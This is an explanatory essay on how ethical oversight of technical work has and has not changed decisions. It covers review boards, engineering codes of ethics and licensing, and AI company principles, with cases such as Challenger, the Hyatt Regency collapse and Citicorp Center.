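# Ethical oversight in technical work: when it has changed decisions, when it has been ignored, and what AI labs can learn

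## What ethical oversight of technical work is, and how to tell whether it changed anything

Ethical oversight of technical work is any arrangement by which someone other than the person doing the work examines it for harm or wrong and can comment on it, change it or stop it. Examples include a hospital's ethics committee, the board that must approve a drug trial before the first patient enrols, a space agency's safety office, the inspector who visits a nuclear plant, and the team at an AI company that examines a model before release. Their powers differ greatly. Some have stopped projects, while others have written careful objections that nobody acted on. The practical question is when ethical review changes what engineers build, and when engineers and their managers ignore it.

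Some resistance is normal, and the sociologist Andrew Abbott gave a general reason for it. His *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) examined lawyers' complaints about unqualified competitors in England and two American states, and argued that control of work is central to a profession and that competition over work determines the history of professions. His later book extended the argument to professions in general, which compete for "jurisdiction over solvable problems", as a 2019 review titled *The system of professions* put it. On this account, an ethicist who calls a design unacceptable is claiming part of the engineer's work, and can expect a dispute over that claim as well as over the design.

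### The five steps of a review

Reviews in very different settings run through the same steps:

1. Something triggers the review, such as a rule, a date in the project schedule, a worried employee or an accident.
2. The reviewer gets information about the work, usually from the people doing it.
3. The reviewer forms a judgement.
4. The reviewer has some power over the decision, anywhere from persuasion to a veto.
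5. A refusal has some consequence for the project, for a manager who goes ahead anyway, or for the reviewer.

In a hypothetical case, a company makes insulin pumps that patients wear day and night. Its engineers want the pumps to install new software automatically at 3 a.m., because patients put off updates and the old software has faults. A company rule requires review of any change that could interrupt dosing, so the lead engineer sends the plan to the safety and ethics reviewer, with results from 400 test pumps. The reviewer notices that the update stalled in two of them, and each delivered no insulin until someone restarted it. A sleeping patient would not know that the pump had stopped. She concludes that a pump should update only after the patient is awake and has pressed a button.

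Suppose the company's review is advisory, so the decision-maker can reject the reviewer's conclusion. The head of product reads her memo, weighs it against a launch date six weeks away and the harm that old software does, and ships the overnight version. At most, he has to write down his reasons. When management proceeds against a reviewer's conclusion like this, it is called an override. Now suppose the review is binding, so the work can't go ahead without the reviewer's approval. The head of product can argue with her or pay for more tests, but he can't overrule her. The engineers add the button, and the launch slips by a month.

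Medicine has nearly pure examples of both advisory and binding oversight. The American Medical Association wants hospital ethics committees to act as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers". Nobody has to accept a committee's recommendation, although a physician who does not follow one should explain why. Research on human subjects, by contrast, needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before it begins. The US drug regulator's rules, reproduced in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), let an IRB approve a study, reject it, or require changes as a condition of approval. Under eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, officials at the university or hospital running the study may turn down research that an IRB has approved, but may not approve research that an IRB has not approved.

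A veto is of little use if the work never reaches the person who holds it, or reaches her without the important facts. The US Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees IRBs, keeps a list of the violations it has found, and they cover almost every step of a review. OHRP (2009) describes studies that began without any review, boards that approved research on too little information about its risks, and boards whose members lacked the expertise to judge the research. It also describes an institutional official rescinding or delaying a board's suspension of research, which the regulations forbid. The list shows that such failures happen under binding review, but not how often. At the pump company, an engineer could avoid review without defying anyone, by filing the overnight update as routine maintenance that needs no review.

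Advisory review can have more force than its formal authority. A head of product who is free to reject a reviewer's advice may well take it if he expects the reviewer's memo to come up in court after a patient's death.

### What counts as a changed decision

A review changed a decision if the organisation did something different from what it would have done without the review. This often doesn't match the record of approvals and rejections. If a reviewer rejects a project that management had already decided to drop, the review has changed nothing. A reviewer who has approved every proposal for five years may still have changed many of them, if engineers redesigned their proposals beforehand to get her approval.

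The pump company could stop the overnight updates, alter them by adding the button, or delay them for two more months of tests and then ship the original version. It could also record the reviewer's objection in the file and ship on time with nothing changed, or the plan might never reach her.

Stopping or altering the updates counts as a change, provided the company would not have done the same anyway. Delay is also a change, though a small one for patients unless the extra tests find something. An objection that stays in the file has not changed this decision, even if a court or later reviewer uses it. The case in which nobody refers the plan is harder to classify. The engineers may have deliberately kept the update from the reviewer, which would be a failure of oversight. But if they dropped the idea early because they knew what she would say, oversight worked about as well as it ever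 does, and with as little effort.

### Decoupling

An organisation can also hold reviews for years and still build exactly what it would have built without them. *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), offers an explanation that writers on AI ethics still use. It argues that organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures partly because public opinion, the law and important constituents expect a proper organisation to have them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and enforcing them takes time and money. Close enforcement would also create a public record of everywhere the organisation falls short. So the organisation keeps the structure and loosens its connection to daily work.

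This is called decoupling, which means adopting a formal policy or office while daily work goes on as before. Meyer and Rowan wrote that when this happens, goals become vague, data on results disappear from view, and inspection becomes ceremonial. One of their examples is "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Their article offers a theory with illustrations, many from schools and hospitals, and does not measure how common decoupling is. They thought the good faith inside such organisations was mostly real, and that people who believed in the formal structure also worked hard behind the scenes to make things work out.

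*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics workers in technology companies, describes two kinds of decoupling. In the first, daily practice has little to do with the policy. In the second, people follow the policy, but it has only a loose connection to the results it was supposed to produce. The pump company would have the first kind if software updates never went to the reviewer. It would have the second if she saw every update and completed every form, but the pumps were the same as they would have been without her. An auditor who checks only whether the reviews took place will find the first problem but miss the second.

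Decoupling looks like compliance from outside. OHRP's list of violations includes IRB meetings with "little substantive review", where nobody presented or discussed the individual studies under review. A visitor to such an institution could have seen a membership list, a calendar of meetings and approval letters, but would have had to ask what the members talked about to find the problem.

A company that publishes principles or sets up an ethics office is not necessarily acting in bad faith. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, describes "ethics washing" as the failure to turn principles into regular practice, and mentions as one obstacle that companies often leave ethics out of their performance measures. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), another study of AI ethics work in industry, finds that where nobody is formally accountable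 for turning principles into results, individual employees may still have considerable discretion to reshape their organisations. The influence of a decoupled office may therefore depend heavily on who runs it, so it is risky to judge an arrangement from its organisation chart.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the two agencies overseeing IRBs check whether boards follow the regulations but have never assessed how well boards protect people. IRBs should be easy to evaluate, since they have legal force, they keep minutes, and the US has about 2,300 of them. The report attributes the lack of assessment partly to a lack of validated measures and partly to IRBs being only one safeguard among several. It recommended that the agencies work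 out how to measure effectiveness. By June 2024, the agencies had formed a working group and gathered opinions, and GAO counted the recommendation as partially addressed.

The health department's advisory committee, SACHRP (2023), recommended more inspection, accreditation and training for the short term, while conceding that these are proxies for effectiveness. It called the training of board members a "surrogate endpoint", the medical term for a measure, such as a blood test result, that researchers track when they cannot wait for the disease itself. Academic research also favours proxies. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that 53% of the papers it analysed assessed the structures and protocols of review boards, while 25% looked at the outcome of review.

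Comparing results before and after an ethics committee starts work may not show whether the committee is effective. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, give the example of injuries to research subjects rising after a research ethics committee (known in the US as an IRB) is created. The committee may be failing, or researchers may have moved on to more serious diseases, where a larger possible benefit justifies a larger risk.

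Projects that people abandon before review are a worse problem, because they leave no trace. Coleman and Bouësseau think that having to ask permission should weed out the most egregious research, since scientists must at least have a plan before they can submit one. This is a plausible argument rather than a finding. If it is right, counts of rejected proposals understate what review does, perhaps by a lot. But a low rejection rate is also what we would expect from a board that approves whatever it receives, so the rate alone is not enough to tell whether review deters bad research.

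Disasters distort the record in the other direction. After a bridge falls or a spacecraft breaks up, investigators question everyone involved and publish the memos. When a reviewer gets a button added to an insulin pump and no patient dies, there is nothing to investigate. Famous accidents are therefore almost all cases where review failed or didn't happen. We can study them to learn how review fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

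Asking the people involved whether they found a review helpful is easy, but their answers are weak evidence of whether it changed a decision. The head of product at the pump company might sincerely thank the reviewer for a thoughtful memo and still ship the overnight version. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that the organisations whose structures owe most to outside expectations will make the most elaborate displays of confidence and satisfaction. Coleman and Bouësseau do, however, include research subjects' experience among the outcomes worth measuring, because one purpose of review may be to make people feel respected. That is a real benefit, but subjects could feel more respected without any change to the study's design.

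There are also more direct tests. GAO suggests mock protocols, which are invented studies that an examiner submits to see how a board judges them. These test the board's judgement but not what happens afterwards. Coleman and Bouësseau suggest sending actors to pose as prospective research subjects, to find out whether researchers obtain consent in the way they told the committee they would. An engineering equivalent would be to take the finished pump apart and check whether the button is there.

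### How much weight different kinds of evidence deserve

Controlled trials are the best evidence of whether review changes decisions. Researchers randomly assign some cases to review and leave the rest unreviewed, then use the unreviewed cases to estimate what would have happened without review. Few settings permit this. No regulator would leave half its nuclear plants uninspected to create a comparison group, for example. A trial also measures only the outcomes its designers chose to count.

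Surveys rank next. They reach many people and can give an idea of how often reviewers are consulted or managers overrule them. But respondents have to remember what happened and then guess what they would have done without the review, and people tend to guess in ways that flatter themselves.

Official inquiries rank below surveys only because each one covers a single case, nearly always one that ended badly. For that case, they are often far better evidence than any other source, since many can compel testimony and obtain documents from the days before the decision. In research interviews, people explain why they deferred to a reviewer or went around her, but the interviewees are usually a few volunteers whose accounts nobody can check.

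Insider accounts rank last as evidence because they may come from an employee who lost the argument or a company that wants credit for its caution, and both have reason to slant the story. They may still be the only evidence available about work done in private. An insider account deserves much more weight when documents from the time support it, especially if they show both the design before the review and the design the company shipped.

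## Engineering codes of ethics

An engineering code of ethics is a list of duties that a professional society adopts for its members. Usually the engineer judges her own work by the code, from memory or by looking it up, and nobody else gets involved unless she reports a problem or a colleague complains about her. If a code changes a technical decision, it usually does so by persuading the engineer herself or by giving her more leverage against an employer who wants something unsafe.

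### From the client's interest to the public's safety

In 1877, long before American civil engineers had a code of ethics, Gabriel Leverich, the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), proposed a resolution that an engineer acts unprofessionally if he stays in his post after his employers overrule him on a serious risk to life and property. The board voted the resolution down and declared it "inexpedient for this Society to instruct its members as to their duties" in their private practice. Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, explains that the society's leaders saw professional conduct as a matter of personal honour and believed that no respectable engineer would put business ahead of the public welfare.

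The codes that came a generation later dealt mostly with business. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, trace the first to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, whose 1912 code made protecting the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first obligation. His duties to the public were mainly to help people understand engineering and to discourage exaggerated claims about it. ASCE's 1914 code had six rules, none of which mentioned the public. A member had to act as his client's faithful agent, and could not damage another engineer's reputation with falsehoods, take over a job already promised to a colleague, undercut a colleague's known fee, review a colleague's work without his knowledge, or advertise in self-praising language.

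By 1915 every major American engineering organisation had a code, and critics were already complaining that the codes gave too much weight to the interests of employers and fellow engineers. The codes also contradicted one another. ASCE forbade members to take any payment beyond the client's fee, while the electrical engineers allowed payments from suppliers if the client agreed.

Just before the Second World War, the engineering societies began work on a joint code. All eight major organisations adopted or assented to it in 1947, and by 1955, 82 national, state and local bodies accepted at least most of it. Luegenbiehl and Davis add that some societies kept their own codes alongside it and gradually returned to them. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, replaced the joint code with its own in 1964. By then, some codes also covered safety.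 NSPE's 1954 canons required engineers to guard against conditions that threatened "life, limb or property" on work for which they were responsible.

In 1976, almost a century after Leverich's resolution, ASCE told its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". This paramount clause puts public safety ahead of duty to a client or employer. The *Summary of US Engineering Societies’ Codes of Ethics*, compiled by NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, shows that by 2019 aerospace, chemical, nuclear, mechanical and electrical engineers all had the clause in their codes. Transportation engineers promised only "due regard" for safety.

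The codes differ on what an engineer must do when a manager overrules her. Under ASCE's code as it stood in 2019, she had to tell her client or employer what might happen. She also had to report in writing to the proper authority if she had reason to believe someone was violating the safety canon. NSPE's code required her to notify her employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate" whenever the overruling endangered life or property. The chemical engineers' code required her to formally advise her employer, but she only had to "consider" telling anyone else. NSPE's code went furthest when a client insisted on plans that broke engineering standards. The engineer could not sign them, and had to notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

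These duties are mostly weaker than the one ASCE rejected in 1877, which would have required the engineer to resign. None of them lets her stop the project. In the insulin pump example, the lead engineer could satisfy ASCE's rule for engineers who are overruled by writing a memo about the overnight updates, and the company could still ship the updates.

The paramount clause also leaves open who counts as the public. Luegenbiehl and Davis use the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 with seven astronauts aboard. The astronauts worked for the client, so on a narrow reading they were not part of "the public", as spectators on the beach were. But if the public means everyone, and holding safety paramount means never putting anyone at risk, engineers could not build aeroplanes, mountain tunnels or chemical plants.

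### What the societies enforced

Engineering societies rarely punished anyone for breaking these rules, according to Luegenbiehl and Davis. They thought a violator was unlikely to be expelled or even formally censured, and even less likely to lose a licence, because most engineers had none. This is an informed judgement rather than a count, and the published ASCE and NSPE histories of their codes also contain no figures on discipline for safety breaches. NSPE has had a Board of Ethical Review since 1954, but NSPE (2026) says the board examines hypothetical cases and gives guidance.

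The societies' rules on price are much better documented. Most of the societies banned competitive bidding until the early 1970s, according to *Is Competitive Price Bidding for Professional Services Ethical?* Section 11(c) of NSPE's 1964 code barred engineers from offering proposals "on the basis of competitive bidding", which it defined so broadly that a client could not compare any prices before choosing an engineer. The US government sued in 1972. In the appeals court's opinion, Judge Leventhal described the suit as being over the 65,000-member society's efforts to enforce that section.

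NSPE admitted that the ban restricted competition but defended it on safety grounds. It argued that engineers competing on price would put less effort into design, leaving clients with inefficient or dangerous structures. The argument has some merit, because a client often can't tell a careful design from a hasty one until something goes wrong. The case reached the Supreme Court in 1978 as *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Justice Stevens framed the question as whether the aim of reducing that danger could justify the ban under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

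The U.S. Supreme Court held that the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) could not justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition threatened safety. Courts judge many restraints on trade under a "rule of reason", based on whether they promote or suppress competition. That test does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful, however sincere the concern for safety. According to NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), the Court thought that standards and qualifications were the proper way to protect the public. The Court also upheld an order forbidding the society to adopt any policy or opinion stating or implying that competitive bidding was unethical.

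Justice Blackmun, in a separate opinion that Justice Rehnquist joined, agreed with the outcome but worried that the majority's reasoning suggested the Sherman Act forbids any ethical rule of a professional society that reduces competition overall. He wanted to leave courts more flexibility. His concern matters for safety rules because a rule that makes every member refuse a certain kind of cheap, dangerous work also restricts what clients can buy.

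The same law forced engineering societies to drop other rules from their old codes. ASCE dropped its bans on undercutting and supplanting colleagues in the 1970s under a Justice Department decree, and dropped its advertising rule in the 1990s. In 1993 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made NSPE stop restricting truthful advertising, and the society revoked two of its ethics board's opinions as a result.

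Antitrust cases are a biased sample of what engineering societies enforced, because government lawyers were looking for restraints on price and had no reason to record a private reprimand over an unsafe beam. But the societies also focused on commercial matters. NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* lists many amendments in the 1960s and 1970s on bidding, fees, free work and advertising. This suggests that the societies could organise collective restraint when their members' income depended on it, though there is much less evidence that they did so for safety.

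### Davis's argument, and the engineer who is not bound

A rule that nobody enforces could still be useful. The philosopher Michael Davis made the best-known argument for this, and he and Luegenbiehl develop it using a decision made the night before the *Challenger* launch. Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. He at first backed his engineers, who unanimously opposed launching in near-freezing weather because the rubber rings that sealed the boosters seemed to wear more in the cold. Then his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and he approved the launch.

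The argument starts with an engineer who has no professional code. Now and then her employer will ask for something profitable that puts other people at risk. She can object only as an individual, and the employer can treat her scruples as a defect and replace her with someone who has none, so following her conscience can hurt her career. If all engineers follow a code that puts public safety first, her replacement will raise the same objection, and the employer gains nothing by getting rid of her.

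Luegenbiehl and Davis conclude that Lund had no good excuse for making an exception of himself. He benefited from a practice that let engineers say no and be taken seriously. He could defend his decision only by pointing to his own interests or Thiokol's, and if every engineer could use that defence, the practice would collapse.

Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that their argument depends on engineers generally behaving as the code requires. Otherwise the code is "a dead letter", and Lund has no professional reason to follow it. They take the unanimous recommendation of Lund's engineers as evidence that engineers did follow the code. This evidence is weak, because people who expect a rocket to explode have enough reason to object without a code.

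The argument is weaker when the employer can hire someone the code does not bind. Suppose the lead engineer at the pump company refuses to build the overnight updates. The company could give the job to a contractor abroad or to a programmer who has never joined an engineering society. Society membership is voluntary, and the electrical engineers' code applied only to members. Some employers have also fired objectors without having a willing replacement ready, as the Bay Area Rapid Transit system did in 1972 when it fired three engineers who had questioned the safety of its automated trains.

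A code of ethics gives an engineer substantial protection only when almost everyone who could do her job follows it. Suppose an employer asks engineers at random until one agrees, and that a share *p* of engineers would refuse. On average he has to ask 1/(1 − *p*) of them. If half would refuse, he needs to ask two people, which is hardly an obstacle. If nine in ten would refuse, he needs to ask ten, and by then he has lost weeks and left a trail of written objections. Real employers don't choose at random and can often guess who will agree, so these figures overstate the protection a code provides.

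NSPE's code also made it harder for engineers to refuse work as a group. The society added a provision on strikes in 1965, and until 2001 the code forbade members to take an active part in strikes, picket lines or other "collective coercive action". Members who agreed with a colleague's objection therefore could not walk out with her without violating the code.

The obvious fix is a law that binds everyone who does the work, including those who haven't joined a professional society. Luegenbiehl and Davis mention law as the only alternative to a shared professional rule, and such a law usually takes the form of licensing.

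### Whether reading a code changes what people decide

Davis's argument covers what happens when engineers follow a code, but not whether having a code makes them follow it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM, the largest society of computing professionals, had just revised its code for the first time since 1992.

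The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who got extra credit, and 105 US software developers with at least five years' experience, who came through a survey company. Participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer, and were randomly assigned one of two descriptions of it. The control group read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other group, 29 students and 49 professionals, read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short form of the code with a link to the full text.

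Each participant then made 11 decisions in random order, choosing one of two actions or answering that they were unsure. Most cases came from questions programmers had posted online about topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting wrongdoing. In one case, which resembled a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber over copied files, the developer could take work data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% chose staying late, both in the group that had seen the code (41 of 49) and in the group that had not (47 of 56).

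The other cases also produced no statistically significant difference for either students or professionals. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the company description, and again found no significant difference.

The responses to a case based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal are more worrying than the null result. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their pollution only when they detected an official test. According to the published response counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had just seen the ACM code said they would build software of this kind, as did 21 of the 56 in the control group. If those answers are any guide to behaviour, an employer would need to ask only two or three developers who had just read the ACM code to find one willing to write test-cheating software. Davis's argument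 depends on a much higher rate of refusal.

The experiment has serious limits, some of which McNamara and colleagues acknowledge. Participants saw the code once, minutes before answering. They said what they would do in imaginary cases, with no boss, deadline or salary to worry about, and nobody would have punished them for violating the code. The control group had also just read that the company prized ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general reminder, not with no reminder at all.

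The sample was also small. In one intellectual-property case, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the control group. With 105 people and a correction for running 11 tests, that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that reading a code once does not have a large effect across all kinds of decisions, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

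People describing the experiment by McNamara and colleagues have often claimed more than it showed. The university announced it under the headline *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it to support the claim that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The experiment reworked a 1998 study of business students that had also found no effect. But McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies, mostly of business decisions, in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present. The NSPE commented in *Can a Code of Ethics Influence Ethical Decision Making In Software Engineering?* (2019) that simply having a code isn't enough, which is about as much as the results support.

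Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards about news stories, and none of them had agreed to build the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known scandals may teach developers more than codes do. The idea is worth testing, but the study did not randomise who knew about the scandal. Students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with, or they may have recognised the case and known which answer looked bad.

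The best source on enforcement, which the experiment left out, is *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a meta-analysis that pooled results from more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. After accounting for other features of the workplace, it found that merely having a code had no detectable effect, while people in organisations that enforced their codes made fewer unethical choices. Much of the underlying research consists of surveys, so part of this link may arise because managers who enforce a code probably also set a better example. The analysis also found that several factors predicted actual behaviour better than they predicted stated intentions, which is a reason for caution about experiments with imaginary cases.

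Other research also supports enforcement but reaches different conclusions about codes on their own. A University of Maryland dissertation, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, also pooled earlier studies and found that codes themselves improved decisions, as did enforcement and support from top management. *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) examined the content of companies' codes, how often and how well managers communicated them, and whether senior and local managers built them into the organisation. Together, these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in the unethical behaviour that employees observed. So the evidence is reasonably good for codes that managers back and enforce, but mixed for codes on their own, which are mostly what engineering societies have had.

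### AI principles as codes

AI companies began to publish their own codes, usually called principles, in the late 2010s. Google's came out of a staff protest against its contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to pull out, and some resigned. In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and about a week later Pichai published the company's AI principles.

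Google's principles ruled out building weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance technologies that violated international norms, and technologies that were likely to cause overall harm or that went against international law and human rights.

Google decided to leave Maven because of the protest, before it had published the principles. The principles may have affected a later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit them. But it also said that it lacked government certifications for some of the work, so it might have withdrawn anyway.

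In February 2025 Google removed the whole list, including the weapons pledge. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together, including on national security. In the new version, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer named anything it would refuse to build.

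Only Google could enforce the 2018 principles. Its executives wrote them, decided what they meant and could change them without anyone else's approval. Employee protests and resignations, like those over Maven, were probably the strongest sanction available. No single employer controls a professional society's code, so a company can't remove the paramount clause, though it can ignore it when it is inconvenient.

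Google faced Davis's problem on a larger scale when it left Maven, because the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir, which had made no such pledge. A joint promise by all the major AI companies would close that gap, but it might conflict with the 1978 decision, since competitors who agree not to sell something can't count on safety as an antitrust defence. It is unclear whether a court would treat a ban on building weapons like a ban on bidding, and Blackmun's opinion shows that the justices disagreed about how far the ruling extended.

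Programmers have since started to write ethical rules for AI systems as well as for the people who build them. Many software projects now include configuration files that tell AI coding agents how to behave. Gao (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 GitHub projects and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Most of the statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. They were mainly about the interests of developers, maintainers and other project members, whereas public frameworks for AI ethics aim to protect users and society. The electrical engineers' code of 1912 had much the same priorities as these files. Gao did not test whether the agents follow the instructions.

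## Professional licences and the engineer's seal

Licensing makes some of the duties in an engineering code of ethics legally enforceable. US states decide who may practise as a professional engineer, require a licensed engineer to approve certain designs, and can stop engineers from practising if they approve those designs carelessly.

### How the seal works

*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, by the chairs of a task force at the ACM, the computing society, describes the usual route to a licence. Under the model law that NSPE promotes, an engineer must earn an accredited four-year degree, pass an eight-hour examination on fundamentals, gain four years of acceptable experience, pass a second examination, and get recommendations from licensed engineers. Most states license people only as a "Professional Engineer", without naming a specialty, so engineers have to judge for themselves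 which work they are competent to do. The state board can fine those who judge badly or take away their licences.

A licensed engineer gets a personal seal. When she stamps it on a set of drawings, she accepts legal responsibility for them, and the agencies that approve roads and buildings expect to see it. Hundreds of people may have worked on the design, but only the person who authorises it for submission needs a licence.

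The seal is a form of binding review, although the reviewer often works for the firm that produced the design. An employed engineer can withhold her seal. Her boss can order her to use a thinner beam and fire her for refusing, but he can't seal the drawings himself. He has to find another licensed engineer, who would be risking her own licence on the same beam. This partly fixes the weakness in Davis's argument for codes, because the employer can no longer turn to someone the rules don't bind. He can still look for someone careless, though, and the seal doesn't show how carefully the engineer checked the drawings.

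### Licensing laws and the industrial exemption

Wyoming passed the first engineering licence law in 1907. School of PE's *The Historical Evolution of Professional Engineering Licensure* (2022) lists barbers, embalmers, horseshoers and pawnbrokers among the trades that already needed licences in the nineteenth century. Texas had no such law until 1937, when a gas explosion at a school in New London killed almost 300 pupils and teachers. According to a state history reproduced in *The Texas Engineering License* (2013), people worried that the public could not tell who was qualified to practise engineering. The legislature passed a registration act as emergency legislation, and the governor signed it in May, about ten weeks after the explosion.

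Every state eventually adopted a licensing law, but most of the laws left out most engineers. The industrial exemption lets manufacturers, utilities and other companies employ engineers without licences. According to a short history by NSPE, some people see the exemption as the compromise that eased resistance to the laws. In Bracken's account, industry argued that licensing was not needed to protect the public if a firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence. The state would license engineers who sold their services to the public, while safety standards and product liability would cover products.

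As a result, most engineers don't have a licence, even in civil engineering, where licences are most common. When the ACM task force looked into it in 2001, about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, compared with 10% of electrical engineers, the lowest share of any field. The lead engineer at the insulin pump company would probably not need a licence, and so would have no seal to withhold from the overnight updates.

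Some engineers still defend the exemption. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), argued that ending it would burden engineers and companies with no additional benefit to public health and welfare. ASME also complained that states have different rules on continuing education and make it hard to transfer a licence, and said it would reconsider if most states adopted a simpler common system.

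Governments have both loosened and tightened licensing requirements for engineering work. South Carolina exempted engineering work on aircraft from licensing requirements in 2013, and NSPE's *South Carolina PEs Push Back Against Industrial Exemption Bill* (2013) credits lobbying by licensed engineers with defeating an earlier version that covered every manufacturer. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, federal regulators required a licensed engineer to approve certain changes to the cementing and casing of offshore wells.

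### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The seal was in force at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City but did not prevent one of the worst structural collapses in American history. The structural drawings carried the seal of Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, and his firm put another engineer, Daniel Duncan, in day-to-day charge.

The design called for two walkways, on the second and fourth floors, to hang one above the other from the atrium roof on the same long steel rods. The steel fabricator found this impractical and proposed two sets of rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and another from that walkway to the second-floor one.

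This seemingly trivial change doubled the load on the critical connections. In the original design, the lower walkway hung directly from the long rods, so each fourth-floor connection held up only the fourth-floor walkway. In the new design, the lower walkway hung from the upper one, so the same connection had to hold up both.

Several people could have caught this. ASCE (2007) reports that the fabricator asked for the change by telephone, and the structural engineer approved it on the understanding that a written request would follow, but none did. The fabricator then became too busy and passed the detailed "shop drawings" to an outside firm, which assumed that the engineers had already designed the connection and did no calculations. A technician at the engineering firm questioned the strength of the steel in the rods, according to Structure magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*,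 but the rods did not fail. The University of Maryland Project Management Symposium's *Hyatt Regency Hotel Walkway Collapse* notes that the architect, the structural engineer and the contractor all stamped the shop drawings.

The walkways fell on 17 July 1981, during a dance contest, and killed 114 people. Federal investigators at the National Bureau of Standards found that even the original design would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's code required. Doubling the load cut that to roughly 30%, and the walkways could barely support their own weight from the day they were built.

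Missouri's licensing board began proceedings in 1984. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) describes a 27-day hearing and 442 pages of findings, after which Duncan, Gillum and their firm lost their licences for gross negligence. Duncan had vouched for the new connection without doing the work needed to confirm it. Neither man had reviewed the shop drawings, though the firm's procedures called for a detailed check of such connections.

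Gillum argued on appeal that by custom an engineer could rely on the fabricator to design connections. The court held that his seal made him responsible for the whole engineering project, including the connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". It also held that the board did not have to show that a particular error caused the collapse. A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove causation, but a board disciplining an engineer only has to prove that he neglected his duty.

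This is a far heavier penalty than any in the engineering societies' published histories. It may also have made other engineers more careful about what they stamped, though nobody can count how many collapses that prevented, if any. At the Hyatt, the threat of losing a licence did not get anyone to do a short calculation. Duncan and Gillum didn't know there was anything to refuse, and they were not resisting pressure from a client.

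### Citicorp Center

In 1978 William LeMessurier found what he thought was an error in his own work. He had designed the steel frame of Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that stands on four huge columns. The columns are in the middle of the sides because a church occupied one corner of the site. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) was the first detailed public account of the story, and it relies heavily on what LeMessurier said.

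After a student called with questions about the columns, LeMessurier calculated the effect of "quartering" winds, which strike a corner of the building and push on two sides at once. These winds increased the force in some of the diagonal braces by 40%. He had recently learned that the builders had bolted the joints in the braces instead of welding them, and the bolts had much less strength to spare.

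A 40% increase in wind force meant a 160% increase in the load on the bolts. Gravity squeezes the joints together while wind pulls them apart, and the bolts resist only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and gravity presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the wind force rises to 140, gravity still presses with 75, so the bolts carry 65, which is 2.6 times as much.

LeMessurier estimated that each year there was a one in sixteen chance of a storm strong enough to bring the tower down. At that rate, the chance of at least one such storm in ten years is almost 50%. A 400-ton damper near the top reduced the annual chance of collapse to one in fifty-five, but it needed electricity, which a storm might cut off.

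LeMessurier considered saying nothing. His insurer told him not to discuss the matter with anyone else, but within days he and the architect told Citicorp, and a week later he explained everything to city officials. Welders worked at night through August and September, covering more than 200 bolted joints with steel plates. Citicorp later settled for $2 million, which LeMessurier's insurer had agreed to pay, and his reputation improved. "If you're gonna kill a guy like LeMessurier, why should anybody ever talk?" asked Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the construction work.

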